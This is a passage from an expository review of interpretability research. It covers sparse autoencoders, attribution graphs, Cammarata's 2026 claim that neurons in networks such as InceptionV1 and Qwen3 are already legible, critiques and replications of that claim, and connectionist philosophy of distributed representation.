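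They then replaced the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction. The model kept 79% of the improvement in prediction that the MLP layer provides, and 94.5% with a dictionary of 131,072 latents. These percentages somewhat overstate how well the method works, because common features account for most of the improvement and many rare ones account for the rest.

A one-layer transformer is also a favorable case, since its MLP affects the output almost linearly. Cunningham and colleagues decomposed the residual stream of two deeper models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. They compared the latents with the stream's own axes, random directions, and the components found by principal and independent component analysis. In the early layers, the latents scored far higher than any alternative. By layer 4 of the smaller model, they scored about the same as independent components, and in the final layer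 they had almost no advantage. The researchers suspected that late features are easier to describe by their effect on the output, which the scoring procedure did not measure.

A second experiment tested causal precision. The model had to complete sentences such as "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to". The researchers ran the model on a version with Vanessa in place of Bob, recorded the latents, and copied some of the recorded values into the run on the original sentence. Shifting the prediction by a given amount took fewer latents than principal components. A dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty did not have this advantage, so sparsity seems to isolate the relevant information.

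### A production model

Both studies left open whether the method would work on a model that people used. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied it to the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model. They trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance of the activations. Many latents in the larger dictionaries were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. Dead latents made up 2% of the smallest dictionary and 65% of the largest, which left about 12 million live latents in the largest.

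One latent in the smallest dictionary first attracted attention because it was active on a misspelled variable, "rihgt", in a short Python program. The researchers narrowed down what it detected by changing the input:

- It was also active on the same mistake in C and Scheme, so it was not specific to Python.
- It was inactive on "rihgt" in an English sentence, so it was not a detector of typing errors in general.
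- It was active on division by zero, on invalid arguments and on writing beyond the end of an array, so it was not about spelling.

The researchers concluded that the latent represented errors in code, though probably not all of them. They then fixed its value while the model was running, a technique called steering. With the latent at three times its normal maximum, Sonnet responded to a correct program with an invented error message. With the latent at a large negative value, Sonnet responded to a faulty program with the output it would have produced without the bug. After a small change to the prompt, Sonnet rewrote the faulty line correctly. This last result depended on details of the prompt, but all three effects fit the label, which the researchers had chosen by reading examples before they tried steering.

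The latents again scored higher than neurons for interpretability. For 82% of a random set of latents, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the latent.

Coverage was much weaker. Sonnet can list all the boroughs of London, but the largest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of them. Whether a concept had its own latent depended mainly on how often the concept occurred. The chance of having one reached 50% at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. By that rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens requires a dictionary with around a billion live latents. Templeton and colleagues thought that finding all the features in all layers with their methods would take much more computation than training the model had. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah compared the missing features to dark matter and gave the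 example of a model that has information about small coffee shops in San Francisco, while the dictionary has latents only for some of the city's neighborhoods. A dictionary that lacks a latent for a specific thing can sometimes still identify it through a combination of a few general latents.

### From features to circuits

A dictionary for one layer shows which features are present there, but not how the network computes one feature from another. The MLP layers in between make this computation hard to trace because their neurons are polysemantic and nonlinear. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it predicts an MLP layer's output from that layer's input rather than reconstructing its own input. Its latents can then be used in place of the layer's neurons.

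In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used a cross-layer version, in which each latent reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Substituting it for every MLP layer gives a replacement model. For a small 18-layer transformer, the largest replacement model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. That makes it a rough copy, although the test was fairly hard because it left out tokens that the original predicted with more than 80% confidence.

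For a single prompt, the researchers correct the copy by adding its remaining errors back in as separate "error nodes", which have no interpretation, and by using the original's attention patterns. The corrected copy gives exactly the same output as the original, but only because it was built to. In this copy, the direct influence of one latent on another is linear. For example, if a "Dallas" latent has the value 3 and its connection to a "Texas" latent has the strength 0.4 (both numbers are made up), it adds 1.2 to the input of the "Texas" latent. That input is the sum of the contributions from all sources. An attribution graph shows the latents as nodes and the contributions as arrows. Even a short prompt can have millions of arrows, so an algorithm keeps only the nodes that matter most for the output. This typically removes nine nodes in ten and loses about a fifth of the explained behavior.

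Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku with 30 million latents. The model completes one of their prompts, "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", with "Austin". It could do this through a memorized link between Dallas and Austin or by first working out the state, and the graph contained both routes. In the longer route, latents for Dallas activated latents for Texas, and latents for the word "capital" activated a group that promotes naming a capital. This group and the Texas latents together activated latents that promote "Austin".

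The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested it by intervening on Haiku itself. Suppressing the Dallas latents weakened the Texas latents but hardly affected those for naming a capital, and Haiku answered with other state capitals. When they suppressed the latents for naming a capital, Haiku gave answers that were not capitals. When they replaced the Texas latents with California latents from a matching prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

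The swap is strong evidence for the intermediate step, because a memorized link between Dallas and Austin gives no reason to expect Sacramento. The changes in other latents are weaker evidence, because the technique holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer, which makes some of the agreement with the graph automatic. The examples Lindsey and colleagues presented were also successes, and they estimated that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The first graphs did not show why attention moves information from one place to another. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) began to explain this.

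### Dictionaries in 2026

Other groups have since rebuilt these tools for models with public weights. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen describe a library that supports small Gemma and Llama models and now Qwen3-4B, all far smaller than today's leading systems. Much recent work puts latents to practical use. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey from October, lists papers on filtering training data, steering models toward refusals, building retrieval systems and interpreting how models reason.

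Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, distinguish pragmatic interpretability, which aims for success on particular safety tasks, from ambitious interpretability, which aims for complete understanding. Most of these uses are pragmatic and do not require the optimistic view to be entirely right. For example, a latent can help to filter data if it is active on the right texts, whether or not it functions as a unit in the network's computation.

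### Why it should work on any model

The case for the ambitious version starts from two hypotheses, linear representation and superposition. Templeton and colleagues write that if one believes them, "the natural approach is" dictionary learning. Bricken and colleagues argue that the result should be meaningful because a network in superposition approximately simulates a much larger, sparser network, whose neurons the dictionary recovers. Neither argument depends on a model's size or training data, as long as the data consist of many sparse features. The method's extension from a one-layer model to Sonnet seemed to support this. By July 2024, Olah saw "very significant progress" on superposition, which a year earlier he would have called the most important open problem.

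The inference relies on five assumptions about features:

- They are linear, so their vectors add up and scale with their values. Olah considers this the essential one, and writes that without it researchers would be "back to the drawing board".
- They are one-dimensional, so that one direction and one number describe each. Olah points out that this is a separate claim. A time of the week, for instance, might vary continuously along a curve, and an SAE would have to cover the curve with many latents.
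- They are sparse. The penalty produces sparse latents in any case, so finding sparse latents does not confirm this.
- They are local to a layer. Templeton and colleagues suspect that training often smears a feature across several layers. The residual stream collects the parts from earlier layers, but a dictionary in the middle of the model cannot include what later layers add. Cross-layer transcoders relax this assumption in part.
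- They are identifiable, meaning that the activations and the demand for sparsity determine one set of directions. Cunningham and colleagues cite theory and experiments in which an L1 penalty recovers the features that generated the data.

The last assumption is the hardest to check on a language model, because the experiments that support it started with known features. Larger dictionaries often split a latent into several more specific ones, and different training runs can produce different latents. Two dictionaries could both reconstruct the activations well and have readable latents, yet give different sets of features.

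## The view that neurons are already readable

Neurons are already part of the network, so researchers can try to read them without first training a dictionary. Most researchers had stopped trying to read neurons one at a time because so many seemed to respond to unrelated things. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that they had given up too early.

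By "clean", Cammarata means that the things a neuron responds to are usually related in a way that a person can follow, not that every neuron responds to only one thing. If he is right, researchers can study neurons directly, without first training a second network to untangle them. He presents this as a working hypothesis in an informal essay. The essay attracted attention partly because he had helped establish the opposite view. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) presented the two best-known examples of entanglement in a real network, both from the image classifier InceptionV1. Cammarata now thinks that he and his colleagues misread both.

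### The cat-and-car neuron

Neuron 4e:55 of InceptionV1 responds strongly to cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual interpretation was that cats and cars share no underlying feature, so the neuron had acquired two unrelated ones. AISafety.info's *what are polysemantic neurons* gives this explanation for a neuron that also responds to cat legs.

Much of the evidence for such interpretations came from feature visualization, in which a program changes an image step by step to maximize a neuron's activation. *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026), a Chinese news report on the essay, describes how this can mislead. The program exploits any shortcut to a high activation, and InceptionV1's training images include so many cats and dogs that whiskers and fur appear in the result even if the neuron detects something else.

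Cammarata's team changed the method by making the program follow the activations that real images produce, and by looking for what suppresses the neuron most as well as what activates it most. They concluded that the neuron detects V shapes. It responds to the pointed faces of foxes, to flames and to the spreading jets of a fireboat, while round objects such as balls and wheels suppress it.

The neuron's responses to foxes and fireboats support the new V-shape reading, because a detector of cats and cars wouldn't be expected to respond to them. But it isn't obvious how a V shape would explain the response to cat legs, and "V shape" is vague enough to fit many pictures. A stricter test would use images chosen in advance and count how often the neuron responds to a V and how often it stays inactive without one.

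### The car among the dogs

The second example was a circuit, a group of connected neurons, in which a car detector in one layer seemed to pass its signal to neurons in the next layer that mostly detected dogs. Olah and Cammarata took this to mean that the network was storing information about the car in the dog neurons, where later neurons could retrieve it.

As a made-up example of how such storage could work, suppose that four neurons each detect a different breed of dog, and that a car adds 0.5 to each neuron's value. A single dog gives one neuron the value 1, so the four values sum to 1, while a car makes them sum to 2. A later unit that adds the four values and subtracts 1.5 is then active for a car and inactive for any single dog. The network can therefore detect the car, although none of the four neurons is a car detector.

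This kind of storage needs a later unit that reads the combination, and Cammarata now reports that nothing in InceptionV1 does. 高 says that in the new experiments, his team used AI agents to trace gradients through the circuit and cut connections in it. They concluded that the supposed dog neurons detect whether an object faces the camera and has two symmetrical sides. Many photographs of dogs and of cars fit that description, and the signal goes to the circuits that classify both. The neurons had looked like dog detectors because the training images contained far more dogs than cars.

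Cammarata adds that this was the only such circuit *Zoom In* showed and the only one he ever saw. As far as he knows, nobody has published a second. If he is right, the original evidence for superposition in a real network no longer holds, although superposition could still occur elsewhere in the same network.

*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the network's early layers, where some neurons detect curves at various angles. An older study, *Curve Detectors*, had already judged those neurons not to be polysemantic. The autoencoders found additional curve detectors that filled gaps in the series, and they split some polysemantic neurons into more uniform parts. Misleading visualizations of single neurons would not explain why the autoencoders filled those gaps. Cammarata got a different result with his own autoencoders, whose features, according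 to 高, responded several times more broadly than the original neurons did. Both findings could be correct for different autoencoders or different layers, so neither settles whether neurons or autoencoder features are the better basis for InceptionV1.

### Retraining InceptionV1

In early studies, almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1 were easy to interpret, which two misread examples would not explain. Cammarata attributes this to weak tools and to an old architecture that made the later layers "overflow". He retrained the network with more recent architectural improvements, on the same data and at the same size, and reports that 99–100% of the neurons in the new last layer are easy to interpret.

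He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly legible. A small version might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a large one has separate neurons for specific cars. Under the theory of superposition, a small network should instead put unrelated things into the same neuron because it has too few neurons to represent them separately.

In the most extreme test of this, as 高 recounts it, Cammarata reduced a layer known as 3b from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. The layer has no residual stream around it, so information could not bypass the bottleneck. All 10 neurons were interpretable, and each responded to a wider range of features than the original neurons had. One neuron for curves and rings replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles, and two others covered a range of circles.

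The result separates the two theories less clearly than it seems to. Elhage and colleagues found in their toy models that features which always occur together merge when dimensions are very scarce. Detectors for curves at neighboring angles often respond to the same curve, so they should merge under either theory. Rare, unrelated features would be a better test, because the theory of superposition clearly predicts arbitrary mixtures of them.

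The 99–100% figure also applies only to the improved versions. Cammarata says the original architecture still produces messy deep layers when he retrains it. He followed some of the least legible neurons in these layers and found that they had spread to neighboring features that made sense. This is a weaker claim than saying the neurons are legible, because someone who looks only at the finished neuron may still not understand it.

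### Growth by offshoots

Cammarata calls this kind of spreading "recursive generalization" and compares it to a tree branch putting out smaller branches. His main example is a neuron in a language model that at first detected "iy". During training it came to detect "diy" as well, and later also "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Each step is easy to follow, but someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would call the neuron polysemantic.

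The idea first appeared in a subsection of a 2021 paper that Cammarata worked on, before he had watched neurons develop during training. He has since done so, and he says the pattern holds everywhere he has looked.

In superposition, features share a neuron because they seldom occur together, so one feature gives no clue to the others. If a neuron instead grew by offshoots, its contents are linked, and researchers can look for the links. However, a long enough chain can link almost anything. 高 gives the example of a neuron for rapeseed flowers that spreads to yellow things, to round things, to dogs in flower fields and finally to broccoli. A researcher who starts from the finished neuron and invents such a chain has explained very little. Records from training are much better evidence, because they show whether the neuron acquired its responses in that order.

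### Poles, and an audit of a language model

In 2023, neurons in language models scored very low on interpretability. The median neuron in Bricken and colleagues' one-layer transformer scored 0 on a scale that went up to 14, and an automated project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. In 2026, Cammarata reported that preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a language model with 32 billion parameters, found about 90% interpretable. The new figure counts "poles" rather than neurons, and the definition of a pole depends on how neurons work in most current language models.

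Such a neuron, known as a SwiGLU neuron, computes two dot products with its input x instead of one. Their results are called the gate and the up value:

g = w_gate · x

u = w_up · x

activation = SiLU(g) × u, where SiLU(g) = g / (1 + e^(−g))

SiLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU. SiLU(g) is close to g when g is large and positive, and close to zero when g is large and negative. With g = 3, the activation is about 2.86 × 2 = 5.7 for u = 2 and −5.7 for u = −2. With g = −3, the gate is nearly closed, and the activation is only −0.28 for u = 2 and 0.28 for u = −2.

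The neuron then multiplies its activation by a fixed vector and adds the result to the residual stream. A strongly positive activation adds this vector, and a strongly negative one subtracts it. These are the neuron's two poles, and they can have different functions because different inputs lead to each.

Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of the poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and his team does not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. He found similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3.

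Between 2023 and 2026, models became far larger and better trained, and Cammarata believes that better models are easier to interpret. Tools also improved, and AI agents can now run many experiments on each neuron. But tools still make some neurons look polysemantic when they are not. One neuron that detected the Titanic seemed to have several unrelated functions because the tool examined only the preceding text. The tool missed that the neuron was often detecting that the next word would be "boat".

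The third change is the standard for success. The new audit counts a neuron with one job at each pole as two clean poles, even though the neuron has two jobs. Cammarata is also less troubled by two related jobs than someone who wants one meaning per neuron would be. The result depends, too, on how weak an activation the researchers include. A neuron for Donald Trump, for example, responds weakly to MAGA hats and people connected with him. In the sets that Cammarata examined more closely, about 97% were free of arbitrary mixtures when he considered only strong activations, but the samples were small. Bricken and colleagues, by contrast, had rated neurons across their whole range of activation.

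So the rise from 1.7% to 90% reflects both real changes in the models and tools and a change in the question. Cammarata acknowledges much of this. He wanted to leave the number out, but early reviewers "felt unanchored" without one, and he asks readers to treat it as a rough pointer. Meanwhile, other researchers reported different findings. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) reported clean examples of both monosemantic neurons and superposition in language models, and *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, January 2026) still described polysemantic neurons as widespread.

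### Removing the weak activations

The first of the technical results promised in the essay appeared on November 10. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), a Goodfire team that includes Cammarata, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Its MLP layers consist of many smaller MLPs, called experts. A router chooses a few of them for each token, and one shared expert is always on.

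The researchers first tested how many neurons matter at any one moment. The chosen experts in each layer have 4,096 neurons in total. For each token, the researchers kept the 320 with the strongest activations and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's loss, which measures how far off its predictions are, rose by only 2.9%. A hypothetical loss of 2, in natural-log units, would rise to about 2.06, and the model's typical probability for the correct next token would fall by about 6%.

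This means that a researcher explaining one prediction can ignore most of the activations without losing much. It does not mean that the model could do without 92% of its neurons, because a different set of 320 is strongest on each token. The neurons have most of their effect when their activations are above the 97th percentile (the positive pole) or below the 3rd (the negative pole), which makes the earlier audit's focus on strong activations more reasonable. But the loss is averaged over a lot of ordinary text, and a small average rise can hide a large one on rare inputs.

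### Sorting a neuron's roles

Tigges and colleagues next asked how many different things a neuron does. They point out that if one looks only at the texts that activate the neuron, the answer depends on what one counts as a single concept, so they also looked at its connections. For each strong activation, they traced which earlier neurons caused it and which later neurons used it, and they call the result a subcircuit. They then grouped similar subcircuits into "modes". Two texts belong to the same mode if the neuron is activated and used in much the same way on both, even if the texts look unrelated.

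Most neurons had either a single mode or one mode that accounted for nearly all of their effect. One neuron, for example, has a main mode for Colorado and a rare one for tornadoes. When a neuron had several important modes, there were few enough to describe. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic, but claim that a short list of roles covers a neuron's important activations.

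This is better evidence than a list of texts because it concerns what the network does with the neuron. But any method requires choosing a rule for how similar two subcircuits must be to be grouped together, and a looser rule gives fewer modes.

A researcher could also look for roles in any other direction in the layer's space, such as a random mixture of many neurons. If random directions also had one or two tidy modes, the result would reflect the method rather than anything about neurons. Tigges and colleagues include random-direction baselines for this comparison, which is the study's most direct check on whether the neuron basis is better than any other. They conclude that neurons are atomic units of computation.

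### Testing the descriptions

Finally, AI agents experimented on the neurons and wrote a description of each in ordinary language. The researchers tested the descriptions in three main ways:

- Detection. Another model read a description and judged whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- Simulation. A model used the description to estimate the neuron's activation token by token, and the researchers put these estimates in place of the real values. When the neuron was highly active, this undid 73% of the damage that its removal caused, measured against the most that could be undone.
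- Writing new inputs. Using the descriptions, a model wrote texts that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The first test is the easiest. Random text seldom relates to Colorado, so the description "American places" would do well for a Colorado neuron, although it wouldn't distinguish Colorado from Utah. The second test is much harder to pass with a vague description, because the estimates have to work inside the model. If removing a neuron raised the loss by 0.010 and at most 0.008 of that could be recovered, a result of 73% would mean that the description recovered about 0.006. But the test covers only high activations, where the descriptions are most precise. The third test shows that a description identifies something that drives the neuron, although the neuron may also respond to other things.

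### Evidence from other groups

Researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, returned to neurons before Goodfire did. In November 2025, they showed that circuits built from neurons can be both sparse and faithful, meaning that they contain few neurons and still account for what the model does. Such a circuit can serve the same purpose as the attribution graphs of Ameisen and colleagues. But it uses the model's own neurons, so it doesn't require a replacement model, which is a trained copy that can differ from the original.

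A second group, Shone and Dunlap, looked at what neurons write to the residual stream instead of what they respond to. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), written as part of a fellowship program at Anthropic, describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the Gospel of John. Judged by its inputs, the neuron is clearly polysemantic, but in both cases it writes "John". An automated description of when the neuron is active did not mention the name.

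A neuron always adds a multiple of the same vector. If that vector stood for two unrelated concepts, the model would get both whenever it needed one of them. Shone and Dunlap found that this happened in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that neurons' outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most layers when moved to other layers.

Third, they found that making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, much as Hinton and colleagues had found with their network of twenty words. But the neurons involved generally represented concepts related to the fact. This fits what Olah calls composition, a kind of distribution in which each part stays readable.

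Neurons also seem to be useful in practice. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used neurons for three tasks without training a dictionary. Neurons selected to detect harmful text did better than keyword search, though usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples. Steering a model's behavior with neurons worked about as well as trained methods, and neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviors in finetuned models.

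### A smaller share but a larger number

All of Tigges and colleagues' sparsity figures come from one model. At the end of November, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reported a similar measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The test allowed each model's loss to rise by the same 2.9% and counted how many neurons the model had to keep on each token.

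In the four families of dense models, which have no experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed per token rose about 20-fold:

| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
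| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

These numbers don't contradict the claim that single neurons are readable, but they make it less useful for understanding a whole model. At ten words per neuron, describing what the largest Gemma 3 model does on a single token would take nearly three million words. Most questions need far fewer, because a researcher explaining one answer can leave out the neurons that don't affect it, which is why Transluce's neuron circuits are small. Still, the test suggests that the amount to read grows with the model, and today's leading models are probably much larger than any of the 23.

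inneratom-ai also examined the mixture-of-experts result more closely. Tigges and colleagues had left the shared expert untouched. If one counts its neurons as well, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons instead of 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together brings the share down to 12% for the same rise in loss. By either count the model is sparse, though less so than the original figure suggests.

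The router can also make neurons look more selective than they are. An expert that receives mostly computer code will contain neurons that seem to respond only to code. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai replaced the router with a standard clustering method to sort the same tokens into groups, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity in those models came from the sorting. This may not apply to the model that Goodfire studied, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token, and inneratom-ai has not yet tested it there. A further study will check Cammarata's figure of 90%.

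### What the critics dispute

Most of the public criticism came before the technical paper. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, includes three skeptical reactions. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch that leaves the basic problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings, and objected that the essay misleads the public about the state of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting, but it did little to change his overall view of interpretability.

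Cammarata replied that some readers had taken his claims too far, that the news was not a full solution, and that technical results on language models would follow soon. The paper by Tigges and colleagues partly answers Potts's first point, since it replaces impressions with measurements, but it does less to answer Hilton. The 90% figure for poles with one main job and the 0.01% figure for understanding can both be roughly right, because they measure different things. Someone could accurately describe every neuron in a model and still not know how thousands of them together produce a proof or a lie.

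Nanda's judgment fits the direction his team had already taken. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda and colleagues explained that they had moved from ambitious to pragmatic interpretability, where it matters less which basis is natural.

*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) accepts much of the work but raises a different objection, arguing that results like these depend on the prompts that researchers study. Interpretability is meant partly to anticipate behavior that nobody has seen yet, and a description that holds on ordinary text could fail on the unusual inputs that matter most for this. The texts that Goodfire's agents wrote to activate neurons more strongly than any in the collection go somewhat beyond ordinary data, but the agents chose them to fit the descriptions, so they are unlikely to expose a role that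 the descriptions leave out. The post also notes that nobody outside the leading labs knows whether the methods work on models with unpublished architectures.

Goodfire, which develops interpretability tools, also has a commercial interest in people believing that networks are readable. Longterm Wiki's *Goodfire* puts the company's valuation at $1.25 billion in February 2026. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Goodfire's stake in the question makes the results from Transluce, from Shone and Dunlap and from inneratom-ai especially valuable.

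Even if the neurons are as readable as Cammarata believes, they are only one part of a transformer. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) doubts that superposition occurs in the MLP layers but expects it in the residual stream, which has no neurons. Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, similarly regards the MLP layers as fairly sparse and tractable already in The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, but expects the residual stream and the attention layers to need other tools. Cammarata considers it an open question how much combinations of neurons matter. If they matter a great deal, a list of what each neuron does may leave out most of what the network represents.

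## The view that a distributed code has no separate parts to read

Cammarata and the researchers who train sparse autoencoders disagree about where a network's readable parts are, but both expect to find some. In his 2023 note on distributed codes, published on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Olah treats splitting a representation into independent components as necessary for understanding a network. In the 1980s and 1990s, some philosophers and cognitive scientists who studied connectionism, the use of neural networks as models of the mind, argued that some networks have no such components. Their networks were tiny, but the argument does not depend on size.

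### Below the level of concepts

Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, distinguished two levels for describing a network. The conceptual level uses the concepts that people consciously apply to a task, while the subconceptual level uses the network's own units, activations and weights. In one of Smolensky's examples, a network that forms the past tense of English verbs turns "go" into "went" at the conceptual level. At the subconceptual level, "go" is a large pattern over fine-grained phonetic features, such as "roundedness preceded by frontalness and followed by backness", and each unit takes part in many such patterns.

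Smolensky's hypothesis is that a complete, formal and precise account of such a system is generally possible only at the subconceptual level. An account in everyday concepts will generally be incomplete, informal or approximate. The network could still be readable in part. The phonetic features in the verb model, for example, mean something to a linguist, even though none of them is a word. The hypothesis would explain the gaps in the dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, but an imperfect method would explain them more simply. Smolensky formulated the hypothesis without arguing that it was true.

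Another of Smolensky's examples is a harder case for dictionary learning. *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism* (Stich, 1994) describes a network that represents different scenes involving coffee. It has no single pattern for coffee, because each possible pattern includes traces of the scene. In a word-prediction network by Jeffrey Elman, every occurrence of a word has its own internal representation. A dictionary assigns each feature one fixed direction. If all the coffee patterns share a component, a dictionary can find it and treat the rest as context, but no single direction will work well if each pattern only resembles some of the others.

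### What it means to share storage

The philosopher Tim van Gelder's thesis, *Distributed Representation*, defines distributed representation as superposition, in which one state represents many contents at the same time. The LibreTexts textbook chapter *Local versus Distributed Representations* quotes his later definition, under which two items are superposed if the same resources represent both. These resources can be units that carry several patterns, or weights that store several associations. Spreading one item over many units is not enough for superposition, because those units might represent only that item. Van Gelder also accepted that superposition comes in degrees, since items can share only some of their resources.

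His term covers more than "superposition" does in interpretability research. It also includes the merely rotated code, in which two features at right angles share two neurons and a simple readout still recovers both. Features can therefore share all their neurons and still be completely separable.

### Sixteen propositions in one network

The best-known argument against separate parts is in Ramsey, Stich and Garon's *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (1990). They trained a network called Network A to judge sixteen propositions about dogs, cats and fish. Ten were true, such as "Dogs have fur", and six were false, such as "Fish have legs". The network had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit, with 68 weights and five added constants. Eight of the inputs encoded the animal and eight the property, so "Dogs have fur" was 11000011 00001111. Training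 stopped when the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also correctly judged "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales", which were not in its training set.

They then trained Network B on the same propositions plus "Fish have eggs". The weights of the two networks differed in many places, but no single difference corresponded to the new proposition the way an added entry would in a conventional database.

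Ramsey and colleagues used these networks to challenge folk psychology, the everyday practice of explaining what people do by their beliefs and desires. Suppose that a butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the night at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and also that the train is out of service. If he concludes that the butler is lying, he may have used the first belief, the second or both. People assume that the question of which one he used has an answer, even if nobody knows it. Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, sets the argument out in four steps:

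1. The network has no distinct part that one can interpret as the representation of a single proposition.
2. Therefore, the representation of a particular proposition cannot be said to play a causal role in what the network computes.
3. Folk psychology requires particular beliefs to play causal roles on particular occasions.
4. Therefore, if the best models of human thought are networks of this kind, folk psychology is false.

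The conclusion depends on human memory working like Network A, which Ramsey and colleagues did not claim. They also noted that someone certain that beliefs exist could use the argument against connectionism. Only the first two steps of the argument matter for interpretability. If they hold for language models, it makes no sense to ask which stored fact produced an answer.

Ramsey and colleagues also argued that any number of networks could be trained to store "Dogs have fur", and they saw nothing that all of these networks would have in common in their units and weights. They called the networks a "chaotically disjunctive set". Bricken and colleagues found closely matching Arabic latents in two separately trained transformers, which counts against extending this argument to activations in language models.

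### A stored item without a place of its own

Egan accepts the first step for many networks but denies that the second follows. The inference also requires that only something with a distinct place can be a cause, and Ramsey and colleagues gave no argument for that. Egan draws a comparison with genetics, where one thing at a higher level may look like an arbitrary collection at a lower level. A gene causes sickle cell anemia, although the chemical structure that realizes the gene probably has no special significance in biochemical theory.

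The philosopher Andy Clark similarly thought, according to Stich, that it is fairly straightforward to give individual beliefs a causal role even if their storage is "inextricably mushy". Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, offered a small network as a counterexample. They read Ramsey and colleagues as assuming that if the units and connections that encode one item are active, every other item encoded in them must be active too. According to Egan, one can add or delete a single item in Forster and Saidel's network even though its storage is distributed.

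The memory of four weights shows how this is possible. Subtracting item c's shares changes all four weights but not the answers for a and b, because c's shares cancel on those inputs. Item c therefore determines the answer on some occasions and has no effect on others, as a belief is supposed to, even though no weight is reserved for it.

A critic can object that these examples may contain nothing both truly distributed and causally separate, since an item's share of the weights might not be truly distributed and the weights themselves might not be separate. The four-weight memory partly supports this objection, because deleting one item would disturb the others if their patterns overlapped. In *The causal and explanatory role of information stored in connectionist networks*, Haybron (2000) defends explaining a network's behavior by selected items stored in it. He likewise argues that any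 problem with such explanations comes from items sharing storage, not from spreading an item over many units.

Ramsey and colleagues had anticipated some of these replies, including the suggestion that a belief might be the pattern of activations that a proposition produces. In Network A, "Dogs have fur" produced the values 0.21, 0.75, 0.73 and 0.12 in the four hidden units. They objected that such a pattern lasts only as long as the input, whereas people still believe that kangaroos are marsupials while thinking about something else. That is a good objection to a theory of belief, but it matters less for interpretability, where researchers want to know what a network is representing on the current input.

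They also conceded that a hidden code with separate parts might exist and that finding one would seriously undermine their argument, but they left it to their critics to prove it. Lindsey and colleagues have since provided some of that evidence. Asking whether Claude 3.5 Haiku gets from Dallas to Austin by way of Texas is the same kind of question as asking which belief Clouseau used. Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas latents with California latents and showed that the intermediate step was a cause they could identify and replace, at least on that prompt.

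### Parts other than propositions

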